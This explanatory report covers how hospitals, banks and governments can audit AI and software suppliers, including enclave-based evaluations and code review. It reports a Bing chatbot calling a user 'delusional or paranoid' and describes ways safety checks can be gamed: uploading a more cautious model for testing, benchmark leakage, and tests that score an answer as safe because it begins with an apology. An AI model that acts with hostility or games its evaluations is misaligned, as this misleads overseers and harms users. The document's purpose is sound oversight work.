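The EU's detailed rules under DORA give banks some of that influence. Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* lists conditions for relying on a certificate or audit report. The bank must be satisfied that the auditor is competent and used a widely recognised standard. The auditor must have tested whether the key controls operate effectively, which seems to rule out a Type 1 report. The bank also needs a contractual right to ask for the scope to include other relevant systems, and must keep its right to carry out individual and pooled audits.

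The right to widen the scope is the most useful of these for the hospital. It could ask the supplier to add a control to next year's report requiring an automatic check every morning that the filter is on for each customer, with an engineer investigating any failure. The accountant could test this the same way as the closing of accounts. The hospital should also ask for the full report, since OpenAI's terms allow a supplier to provide only a summary where appropriate. The full report lists the individual tests that failed, and an accountant can give a favourable overall opinion even when several did.

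### Microsoft, OpenAI and the test in India

Microsoft has had much deeper access to the AI of its partner, OpenAI, than a bank or a hospital can expect. The two companies have worked together since 2019. Business Standard reports that Microsoft invested to secure early access to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft builds that technology into its own products and sells it through its Azure cloud service, and OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers.

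Microsoft and OpenAI also had an agreed safety procedure. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes dated from 2021. The companies had defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. Staff from both companies prepared files for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, drawing on adversarial tests and outside evaluations where appropriate. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product. Microsoft listed GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, among those that had gone through the joint process.

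In November 2022, months before Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot, a user in India complained that an early version had become hostile. When he suggested sharing screenshots, the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt" and told him he was "either delusional or paranoid", according to Fortune (2023). After the launch, a New York Times journalist had a similarly disturbing conversation with it. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, responded that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. That may well be true, but the user in India had already reported the chatbot's hostility before the launch.

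In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, connected the test to the safety board in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald also published. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the version of Bing tested in India contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased, and that he had been told Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board then learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Part of this is second-hand, as Kokotajlo did not claim to have seen the records.

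In the same article, Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed the account. He said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it. OpenAI said in a statement that it was proud of its safety record, but did not mention India.

An earlier statement from Microsoft did not settle the question either. In 2023 the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". This describes only how the test began, and Microsoft could have replaced the model at any time in the following two years.

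Evidence from a lawsuit later supported Kokotajlo on the main point. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission, and the trial began in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). CryptoRank, summarising the testimony, describes the use of GPT-4 in India as one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman for a few days in November 2023. A witness, Campbell, testified that the model posed no major risk, but that the precedent concerned her because she wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably".

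The trial also raised doubts about OpenAI's own use of the procedure. In a recorded deposition, the company's former technology chief, Mira Murati, said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. The Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer accused Altman of releasing another version, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and falsely telling others it did not need one. Murati was describing her own dealings with Altman, so her testimony carries more weight than the lawyer's accusation. Musk also owns a competitor and stood to gain from damaging OpenAI.

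If the testimony is right, each partner at some point treated the review as optional. Microsoft's access to the technology did not prevent this and may have made it easier, because a company with a model on its own servers can release it to the public without asking anyone. OpenAI's knowledge of its own model was not enough either, since a partner can ignore a warning it has no duty to act on. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers before the Bing launch, and Microsoft went ahead.

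The public argument in 2024 was about which model had answered people in India, and whether anyone had approved it. Two records would have settled that: a log of the model version behind each reply, and the board's dated decisions. To make such records useful, the companies would also have needed to agree whether a trial with a limited group of users counted as a release, since a team in a hurry can easily decide that it does not. A checkable version of the promise might read:

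> Nobody outside the two companies receives a reply from a model above the agreed capability level until the board has approved that use in writing. Each company may inspect the other's deployment logs to confirm this. If either finds an unapproved use, the company responsible switches back to the last approved model within 24 hours.

The last sentence matters most if Kokotajlo's account of the board is correct, because its members would already have known about the test. They worked for two companies that both wanted the product released, and stopping the test would have required someone to confront a partner. An automatic switch back to the older model would instead have required the companies to justify continuing the test.

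## Deciding who may look and where

Once the hospital has the right to inspect its supplier, it has to decide whom to send. The supplier will care a great deal about the choice, because anyone who understands the code well enough to find a fault could also copy the good parts.

### Four kinds of inspector

The hospital could send its own staff. Customers who do similar work to the supplier can be very good inspectors. Google's engineers, who found serious flaws in Intel's TDX, build cloud services on top of it and have a fair idea of what an attacker would try. But engineers return to their usual jobs after an inspection, and they will remember any clever designs they saw. Intel took that risk even though Google also designs processors. Where the two companies are rivals, competition law may also limit what their engineers can tell each other. The hospital doesn't compete with a software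 company, but it probably doesn't employ anyone who could review the code around a language model.

A customer's engineers don't answer to the supplier, but they may still want a particular result. A long list of faults is useful if their employer is negotiating a discount, but they may prefer a short list if the employer has already promised the product to its own customers. The safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared had plenty of expertise, but by Kokotajlo's account it did nothing when it learned of the test in India.

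A large company can lower the risk of leaks by separating its inspectors from its product teams. The inspectors do no product work, keep their notes where product engineers can't open them, and agree not to join a competing project for a year or so afterwards. But the supplier can't see whether the company follows these rules, and the inspectors still eat in the same canteen as the product engineers and have their bonuses set by the same chief executive. The supplier should ask for the inspectors' names and the record of who has opened their notes, which amounts to asking for a limited right to audit the company in return.

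Outside specialists can read everything and tell the customer only their conclusions. They have usually seen more systems than any one customer's staff, but that experience also worries suppliers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A confidentiality agreement can cover a document, but it is hard to enforce against a specialist's hunch that a certain approach works.

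Reporting only the specialists' conclusions protects the supplier but leaves the hospital with little to check. A finding such as "the filter covers every reply" could rest on two weeks of reading code or on a conversation with the chief engineer. One solution is for the specialists to leave their full working papers with a neutral lawyer, who opens them only if the two sides dispute the finding.

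The specialists' independence depends on who pays them and what else they sell. A consultancy may have other business with the company it inspects, as Accenture has with Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all such ties, and want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. Cooling-off periods are sensible, but the field is small, and a strict rule would exclude many of the people who can do the work. A customer could require disclosure from the whole team and a cooling-off period only for its leader.

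A neutral body, such as a government institute or a non-profit with no product to sell, is the most convincing inspector to outsiders. But it has to compete for staff with AI laboratories that pay far more, and a foreign supplier may fear that a government institute will share what it learns with other agencies. Neutral bodies also usually need an invitation, so they have some reason to stay on good terms with the companies they inspect. They would give low priority to a system like a hospital's booking assistant.

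The hospital can combine these options. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. One outside specialist could read the supplier's code while the hospital's IT manager goes through the logs and its nurses write trick questions. The specialist could then tell the nurses that the filter seems weak on amounts written as words, without explaining how the filter works.

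The supplier will also want a say in where the specialist reads the code. Charnock and colleagues list precautions used in other industries, including escorts, on-site reading rooms, and temporary accounts that expire automatically. US courts have developed the most detailed rules of this kind, for cases where the two sides have no reason to trust each other.

### How US courts let opponents read source code

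A software company accused of infringing a patent often has to show its code to a competitor's side. The court sets the terms in a protective order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. Its section on source code is optional, and the two sides can adapt it.

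Under the model order, the competitor's outside lawyers may see the code, but its in-house lawyers and engineers may not. Its technical experts must never have worked for either side or for a competitor of either, and must not be about to do so. Before an expert sees anything, the competitor has to give the code's owner the expert's name and CV, along with a list of everyone who has paid for the expert's work in the past five years. The owner then has 14 days to object. If the dispute reaches a judge, the owner has to prove that the risk of harm outweighs the competitor's need for that expert.

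As a result, a company may receive its own expert's report with passages blacked out, or not receive it at all, according to DisputeSoft's *Source Code Protective Orders* (2019), a guide from a consultancy that supplies such experts. The rule about past employers would be even more awkward in a dispute between AI laboratories, because it would exclude many of the people who have trained a large model.

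The experts read the code in a secured room, on a computer with no connection to the internet or any other computer. They can search the code but can't copy any of it onto a device. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they don't copy anything. This limit matters because a list of the files they opened would reveal what they suspect.

Judges sometimes allow stricter rules. When EPL sued Apple, the court let Apple ban mobile phones from the review and promise a landline instead, according to eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*. EPL's reviewers also had to take their notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. Encryption may well have kept the notes private, but the reviewers still had to rely on their opponent's computer.

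Under the model order, experts can ask for paper copies of the passages they need for a court filing or a report, but they can't print code just to read it elsewhere. If the owner objects to the amount, the experts' side has to justify it. The model order sets no page limit. eDiscovery Law's *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2014) describes another case, in which Apple asked the court to presume that anything over 30 pages was excessive, and to cap printing at 250 pages or 10% of the code, whichever was greater. The court rejected both numbers as arbitrary. At 50 lines to a page, 30 pages would hold about 4% of the code that Intel added to TDX before Google's second review.

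The order can also bar anyone who has seen the code from helping to write or amend patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. Without this bar, a lawyer could read a competitor's code and then draft a patent to cover it. The bar applies only to patent work, so it would not stop an expert from building a competing product.

Courts have also used this kind of order in a dispute about safety. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the *Case Protective Order* (2011) to govern how the two sides handled source code in lawsuits over Toyota cars that allegedly accelerated on their own.

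Commercial partners can borrow much of this, with some changes. A judge can punish someone who breaks a protective order, but the hospital's supplier would have to sue for breach of contract and prove what the leak cost, so it will want a fixed penalty in the contract. It may also want a broader bar on later work. No good specialist will take the job if it means two years without working for any AI company, but a year without working on competing medical filters is easier to accept.

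The hospital should ask for more than a searchable copy of the code. Experts in a patent case mostly try to show how the code works, but the hospital wants to know whether it fails, so its specialist needs to run the program, change the settings and see what gets through. The contract should list the tools the supplier will install on the computer, since nobody can download a missing one in a room without internet access.

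### The New York Times's searches of OpenAI's training data

In their copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times and the Daily News wanted to find out which of their articles were in the company's training data. OpenAI gave the publishers' lawyers and experts two virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones) to search the data from.

The searches went slowly. Press Gazette reports that the publishers complained to the court of "severe and repeated technical issues". They said they had spent the equivalent of 27 days in OpenAI's restricted environment and were "nowhere near done". OpenAI replied that training data searches were "uncharted waters", which is fair, since few companies had had to let an opponent search theirs. The Times said around then that it had spent at least $7.6 million on the whole case, which is also against Microsoft.

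On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the two machines, according to a letter from the publishers' lawyers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. According to the letter, the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* reports that OpenAI recovered most of the data, but not the folder structure or file names. Without these, a match between an article and text in a file shows that OpenAI had a copy of the article, but not which dataset contained it or which models might have been trained on it. The publishers had to redo weeks of work at significant cost, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*.

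The publishers' lawyers said they had no reason to believe the erasure of their search results was deliberate, and OpenAI denied that it had ruined them. *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (Mealey's, 2024) describes an argument over whether the material was gone or OpenAI had only reformatted it, in which case the publishers could run the searches again. OpenAI has a point, because the training data was still there. But the publishers would have to pay their experts a second time, and an opponent with less money might have given up.

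An accident like this can happen to any inspector who works on a machine that someone else controls. A dishonest host could also erase awkward results on purpose and call it an accident, and the inspectors would find it hard to tell the difference. Moving the data to the inspectors' own machine would avoid this, but the owner would then have to trust them not to copy it.

A few easy precautions would have helped here. The host could let the inspectors save their results every evening to an encrypted disk that stays in the building but only they can open. It could agree not to change the machine without their written consent, and keep a record of every change where both sides can read it. If the host loses the inspectors' work anyway, it should pay for the repeat and extend the deadline.

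### Testing a private model with private questions

Even with those precautions, an evaluator has to enter secret test questions on the model owner's machine, where the owner may be able to read them. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking benchmark leakage in large language models*, found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. The owner could hand over the weights so that the evaluator can keep the questions private, but few owners would agree to that because a model can cost tens of millions of dollars to train (*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, 2025).

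A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator cannot read. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who copied the memory could not read it. The chip can also sign a statement of which software the enclave has loaded, which is called attestation. Anyone can check the signature against certificates the manufacturer publishes.

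Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties can use an enclave to test a model without either seeing the other's secrets. They use PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined. If the hospital had 500 secret trick questions, the procedure would go like this:

1. The hospital or the supplier rents a machine with an enclave. Whoever rents it can switch it off, but gets no other special powers.
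2. Both ask the chip for its signed statement and check that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
3. If necessary, each uploads a dummy version of its secret, such as a few made-up questions, so that the other can write code that works with it.
4. The supplier uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The hospital uploads its questions and the code that marks the answers.
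5. Each reads the other's code, with any secret passages blacked out, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

The supplier could hide a line of code in the blacked-out passages that sends it all 500 questions. To prevent this, a checking program confirms that those passages use only operations from an approved list. The list includes adding two numbers, because that can't send anything anywhere, but excludes opening a network connection.

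Both sides also have to consider what the marking code outputs. If it could print the model's weights as part of its result, the hospital would have a copy of the model. The supplier should therefore read that code as carefully as it would a contract.

### The pilots with GPT-2 and Gemini

OpenMined tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a test of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights, on five rows of a biology dataset. The model and the data were both public, so the test put no secrets at risk. Writing, approving and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to move the files, run the test and return the result.

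Two years later Google put one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported the results on 27 August. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, tested the model with prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. The prompts, which no model had ever processed, covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies.

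"Frontier-class" is a generous description of a lightweight model from 2025. Google does not publish the model's size, but it ran on a single NVIDIA processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the usual two bytes per weight, that memory holds at most 40 billion weights. Trask and colleagues note that the largest models now have trillions of weights and would need many enclaves working together. Using many enclaves also creates a security risk, because someone who watched the timing of the messages between them might learn something about the model's design.

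Trask and colleagues say the enclave slows the computation by less than 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article. They don't report what the pilot cost. The closest public figure is a two-year grant of $10,943,400 for OpenMined's work on enclave testing, listed by Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*, which covers much more than one pilot. The pilot had only one processor to rent, so most of the expense was presumably people's time. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now legal agreements and code review, not computing.

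They also report no scores, so the pilot doesn't show how safe Gemini is. It tested the method, and even for that the testers had to accept a good deal without verifying it.

An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the party that was not supposed to see the prompts, and it also owned the service that checked the chip's signed statement. Outsiders can read the source of the enclave's operating system, but they can't rebuild an identical copy to confirm that Google was running it. The approved list also didn't cover everything, because Gemini depends on some private Google code that would have taken too long to rewrite. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

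The two sides took very different risks. Google's weights never left its own cloud, so Google had little to lose if the enclave failed. AVERI depended on Google in several ways at once, though none of this suggests that Google looked. Repeating the Gemini test on Microsoft's cloud, where the 2024 trial ran, would be more convincing, but Google might be less willing to take part.

The chip makers need to be both trustworthy and competent. The lowest layers of their software are closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them. The pilot's machine relied on Intel's TDX. Intel fixed the serious flaw that Google's reviewers had found there, but an unreported bug could still expose the private data in an enclave.

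Testers also can't use the enclave to confirm that the weights inside it are the ones customers use. A company could upload a more cautious version of its model and pass.

Auditors can also use the same software to check training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with OpenMined to let outsiders run their own safety test on a private training dataset without seeing the data. A newspaper could use something similar to count how many of its articles a laboratory had trained on. In a lawsuit, the newspaper would probably still need to see the matching passages, because the other side would dispute the count alone.

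Enclaves are most useful for questions that are dangerous to share or hard to replace, such as a government's tests of whether an AI system will help with weapons. The hospital's trick questions aren't dangerous to share, and its nurses could write another 50 in an afternoon, so the hospital would do better to spend the money on a specialist who can read the filter's code.

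## Reading the code and what reviewers miss

The filter the hospital's specialist has to read is part of a much larger program, the booking assistant. Suppose the assistant has 60,000 lines of code and she has two 40-hour weeks. At 200 lines an hour, a common rule of thumb for careful reading, she could read 16,000 lines, so she has to decide early what to leave out.

The reviewer starts by mapping where patients' messages enter the system, which parts of the program handle them, and where the replies go out. It helps to have one of the supplier's engineers draw this map from memory, and then to compare the drawing with the code. Any differences show where the staff have lost track of their own system.

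The hospital's claim covers every reply the assistant sent to its patients, so the reviewer looks for every place where the program sends text to patients. She might find four: the website, the phone app, the appointment reminders and the email summaries. She follows a reply along each route from the language model to the patient, noting every point where it could skip the filter. She also traces permissions back from the switch that turns the filter off to everyone who can change it.

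Automated checkers can scan all 60,000 lines in minutes. Some look for common mistakes, such as a password written into the code, and others compare the program's outside components with public lists of known flaws. They raise many false alarms, and standard checkers don't test whether the program does what the supplier promised the hospital. But the specialist can write her own rule to list every place where the program sends a message without calling the filter first.

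Then she reads the most important parts by hand. In the code for the website, she might find this:

```
try:
    allowed = dose_filter.check(reply, timeout=2)
except TimeoutError:
    allowed = True
if allowed:
    send_to_patient(reply)
```

The program gives the filter two seconds to check a reply. If the filter takes longer, the program treats the reply as allowed and sends it. An engineer probably wrote it this way so that patients would not have to wait, and it may work well until heavy use on a Monday morning slows the filter. The reviewer's automated rule would miss this problem because it only checks that the program calls the filter.

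This is only a suspicion, and the supplier may say that another part of the system catches these replies. To test it, she makes the filter take three seconds on a test copy, asks how much ibuprofen a toddler can have, and checks whether a reply giving the dose gets through. If it does, the supplier has something to fix, and the hospital can search its message log for replies that reached patients the same way.

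### How many flaws reviewers find

Researchers measure what reviewers miss by planting flaws in a program and asking developers to find them. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) did this with a web application called Anchor CMS in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*. A later research paper, reposted by HackerNoon, discusses this experiment alongside studies of real review comments. It concludes that developers can spot certain kinds of flaw, but that reviews are not very effective at finding security problems overall.

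*Less is More* (2022) describes an experiment in which roughly 150 developers reviewed code with two planted flaws; 37% found one flaw and 53% found the other. One of the flaws was the use of MD5, an old method of scrambling passwords that experts have known for years to be broken. A participant called it "very obvious", but 79% of the developers who were not told to think about security missed it. When asked why, developers most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience. Others said they had been concentrating on something else, such as whether the code was tidy.

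Developers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect a flaw. This must refer to the odds, since eight times 21% is more than 100%. Multiplying the odds by eight would raise a 21% success rate to about 68%. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) also found that instructions helped. Many developers in its experiment missed a well-known, easy-to-spot flaw, but a good share of others found it when told that the code contained one.

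An obvious remedy is to hire more reviewers. Suppose each of three reviewers has a one in three chance of finding a flaw, and they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all three miss it is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%, so at least one would find it about 70% of the time.

Real reviewers do worse than this because they tend to miss the same things. They took similar courses, work from the same checklist, and have probably all heard the same engineer explain the system. Some flaws are also harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer finds 60% of the easy flaws and 7% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of both. Each still finds about a third overall, but three together find only 57%, because the second and third mostly find easy flaws the first has already reported.

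Briefing one reviewer well may be cheaper than hiring several. Based on the MD5 figures, three developers without instructions would have a 51% chance of finding the flaw, even if they were independent, while one developer with instructions would have about a 68% chance. The hospital should tell its specialist exactly which claim to check and which kinds of failure it fears. If it can afford two reviewers, they should start from different places, perhaps one from the patients' messages and the other from the filter's switch, and compare notes only at the end.

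These experiments don't show how well a professional would do in a real audit. A specialist should know more than the average developer and has weeks to work, but she also has far more code to read. The hospital could estimate how many flaws she misses by asking the supplier to plant ten in a copy of the code. If she finds six of those and nine real ones, a reasonable guess is that she also found 60% of the real flaws, so the code has about 15 and she missed six. This guess is probably too optimistic, since planted flaws tend to be easier to find than accidental ones.

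### Oracle and TikTok's two billion lines

The largest code audit on public record involved TikTok, the video app from the Chinese company ByteDance. American officials feared that China's government could use the app to collect data on its users or influence what they watched. In 2022, TikTok offered the US government a 90-page draft agreement under which outsiders would monitor the app, according to Fortune (2024). TikTok says it spent more than $2 billion voluntarily carrying out parts of the plan.

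The main inspector was to be Oracle, an American software company that also rented TikTok its servers. David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, described Oracle's planned role in a declaration that the U.S. government (2024) filed in court. Oracle would have kept all the source code for the American platform on its own servers, inspected it, and reported regularly to the government. ByteDance would have sent each update to a centre run by Oracle, which would have had to review it before it reached American users. A separate source code inspector would have had access too. The government could also have told Oracle to stop people from downloading or updating the app.

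Officials rejected the plan, partly because of the amount of code. ByteDance told them in 2022 that TikTok had 2 billion lines. Newman compared this with 10 million for Zoom and about 50 million for Windows. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even if ByteDance stopped its regular updates to the code. Newman concluded that "perfect review would be an impossibility".

The table shows how long one person would need to read various programs at 200 lines an hour, working 40 hours a week and 2,000 hours a year.

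| Code | Lines | Hours | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the booking assistant that handle replies | 3,000 | 15 | 2 days |
| Code Intel added to TDX before Google's second review | 34,862 | 174 | Just over 4 weeks |
| The whole booking assistant | 60,000 | 300 | 7.5 weeks |
| Zoom | 10 million | 50,000 | 25 years |
| Windows | 50 million | 250,000 | 125 years |
| TikTok | 2 billion | 10 million | 5,000 years |

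At this speed, Oracle would have needed nearly 1,700 full-time reviewers to finish reviewing TikTok's code in three years. Oracle presumably based its estimate on software doing most of the reviewing.

Nobody reads every line of a program that large, so it matters more whether Oracle could have read the relevant ones. If one line in a thousand affected what users see or where their data goes, Oracle would have had 2 million lines to read, which five people could do in a year. The hospital's specialist saves even more relative to the time she has, since she needs two days for the relevant parts and nearly eight weeks for everything.

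The saving depends on choosing the right parts to read. The specialist's search for places that send text to patients could miss the appointment reminders if an outside text-messaging company delivers them. In TikTok's case, the reviewers would have had to rely heavily on ByteDance's engineers to explain which parts mattered, and a dishonest engineer would hide something in a part that seemed unimportant, such as the crash-reporting code. Reviewers can reduce this risk by spending perhaps a tenth of their time on files they pick at random. They can also list everything the machine sends over the network and find the code that sent it.

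Newman's other objection would apply even if Oracle had read every line. TikTok has a feature called heating, which lets employees boost a video's views by hand. It has ordinary commercial uses, but an employee could also use it to spread propaganda. Reviewers can find the code for heating, but they can't tell from it who will use the feature or why.

Christopher Simkins, TikTok's expert in the same court record, had a reasonable answer to some of this. He said the code review was mainly meant to stop anyone from secretly manipulating the recommendations after Oracle had installed the system. Oracle would also have controlled who could log in, monitored the data leaving its servers, and checked whether the promotion of videos followed TikTok's published policies. Simkins added that Oracle was unlikely to have agreed to a job it couldn't do while the government, one of its major customers,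 was watching. TikTok's spokesperson told reporters that the government had never produced proof of its claims, according to Complete Music Update's *TikTok’s plans to allay data security concerns were simply insufficient* (2024).

Simkins was right that the government couldn't dismiss the whole plan by showing that one part was imperfect. His check on promoted videos deals with heating, the boosting of videos by employees, much better than reading code would. But an employee who boosts a video for political reasons can say it was newsworthy, and Oracle would have had no access to ByteDance's conversations with Chinese officials. The government said it would have had to trust ByteDance for the rest, and that it didn't.

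Congress passed a law forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and the dispute reached the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024). According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, Judge Ginsburg deferred to the officials who had rejected the plan, because they had negotiated with TikTok and Oracle for more than two years. The ruling therefore doesn't establish whether Oracle's review would have worked.

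### Oracle's role since January 2026

President Trump did not enforce the ban, and in January 2026 ByteDance handed control of the American app's data and operations to a joint venture. Fortune (2026) noted the arrangement's resemblance to ByteDance's earlier proposal. The announcement, published by the investment firm Silver Lake, says the venture will continually review and validate the source code, "assisted by" Oracle. The venture will also retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data.

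It is unclear what Oracle's assistance involves. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Oracle in May to ask whether its employees would read any code, and whether anyone had finished reviewing the code that ByteDance originally supplied. He said Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing. He also worried that someone could hide malicious code in an urgent security update. Reviewers would then have to choose between approving the update quickly and leaving users exposed while they read it. The Office of Senator Markey also wrote to the joint venture that a more thorough review means slower updates.

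Oracle is also less independent than it would have been under the 2022 plan. It is now one of the joint venture's three managing investors, with a 15% stake, according to Menow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026), and iClarified (2026) lists an Oracle executive among the seven directors. Reporting a serious problem in the code could therefore reduce the value of Oracle's own investment.

ByteDance kept 19.9% of the joint venture and appears to own the underlying algorithm, which it licenses to the venture. In *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out that the licence might forbid the joint venture from removing some of ByteDance's controls, and that retraining might not remove a bias built deep into the algorithm. They want the joint venture to publish the licence terms and let independent researchers test what users see.

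In July 2026 the Justice Department decided that TikTok in its current form no longer presented the risks that led to its ban on government devices. *DOJ Says Federal Employees Can Download TikTok on Government Devices* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the department relied on the transfer of control to the joint venture. The article mentions no results from the code review. Menow, summarising an October investigation by Politico, says American staff still work regularly with ByteDance's international teams and use the company's messaging system, although the investigation showed no evidence that Chinese authorities had access to American users' data.

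### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems can now find serious flaws in large programs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected partners, identified 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single release of its Firefox web browser. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that ordinary activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate and 11 were low. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

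Some of the bugs had been in Firefox for 15 or 20 years. In one case, a web page could include a table with more than 65,535 rows, the largest number Firefox had room to store there. Mozilla had been testing Firefox for years with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs, but the fuzzers had missed this bug.

Mozilla had tried using earlier models, including GPT-4, to find bugs, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. The newer system gives the model tools to write and run a test for each suspected bug. If the test doesn't make Firefox misbehave, the system can discard the suspected bug before an engineer spends time on it. Mozilla ran many copies at once, each searching a file chosen by people or automated signals. An earlier round with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes, according to Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox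 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The new model accounts for only part of the increase, since Mozilla had also improved the system around it.

Mozilla doesn't say how many suspected flaws were false alarms or how much the search cost, so other companies can't work out from its report what they would pay per flaw. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, which suggests that much of the expense is now in fixing bugs. Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said that his team had found no category of vulnerability that humans could find and the model couldn't. This may be true, but nobody has a complete list of Firefox's flaws to check the model's findings against, and Mozilla says there are more to find.

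An audit is harder in one respect. Many of Mozilla's bugs involve errors in how Firefox uses memory, which a standard tool can detect automatically, but the hospital's timeout flaw wouldn't cause a crash or an error message. For a model to find it, the specialist has to define success, for example by telling the model to make the test copy deliver a reply that mentions a dose and has no filter decision in the log. A hospital that wrote a precise claim into its contract already has most of this instruction.

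She should also keep a record of what the model tried, because it makes a report of "no flaws found" much more convincing. Mozilla's engineers, for example, saw in their logs that the model had repeatedly attempted a type of attack that outside researchers had used before. The attempts failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of Firefox.

Three runs of the same model tend to miss the same problems. If the supplier already checks its code with Claude, the hospital would probably learn more by using a different model and still having a person read the few hundred lines that matter most.

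### Keeping the code away from a third company

Firefox's source code is public, so Mozilla had little to lose by showing it to Anthropic's model. The hospital's supplier keeps its code secret, and most of the strongest models run only on servers that their makers control or rent. If the specialist uses one, she sends the supplier's code to a third company, along with a growing list of ways to attack it. A normal confidentiality agreement would forbid this. The arrangement would be even more awkward if the code belonged to an AI laboratory, because the third company might be its main competitor.

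The AI company can promise not to store the code or train on it, but that is another promise the supplier can't easily check. A safer option is to install a model with public weights, such as Moonshot's Kimi, on a computer in the reading room, which works even without internet access. The hardware is expensive, though, and the model may be less capable than the best ones available online.

The supplier's engineers may already use an AI coding assistant, in which case an AI company sees much of the code every day. The hospital should ask which assistant they use. The specialist could then use the same service through the supplier's account without revealing the code to anyone new. She should write the instructions herself and receive the complete output, so that the supplier can't remove the embarrassing parts.

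### What AI training code reveals about safety

A customer or investor who inspects an AI laboratory may see the code that prepares the training data, trains the model and tests it before release. A reviewer can learn a lot about the laboratory's safety practices from this code. She might find that a filter meant to remove instructions for making biological weapons from the training data only recognises English. She might also find that a test with 400 dangerous questions counts an answer as safe if it begins with an apology, even when the instructions follow in the next sentence.

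The reviewer can also see from the code what happens when a model fails a test. In one laboratory, the release program might stop until two people approve an exception. In another, it might email a manager and continue the release. Both laboratories could truthfully say that they test every model before release, which is a good reason to read the code as well as the policy.

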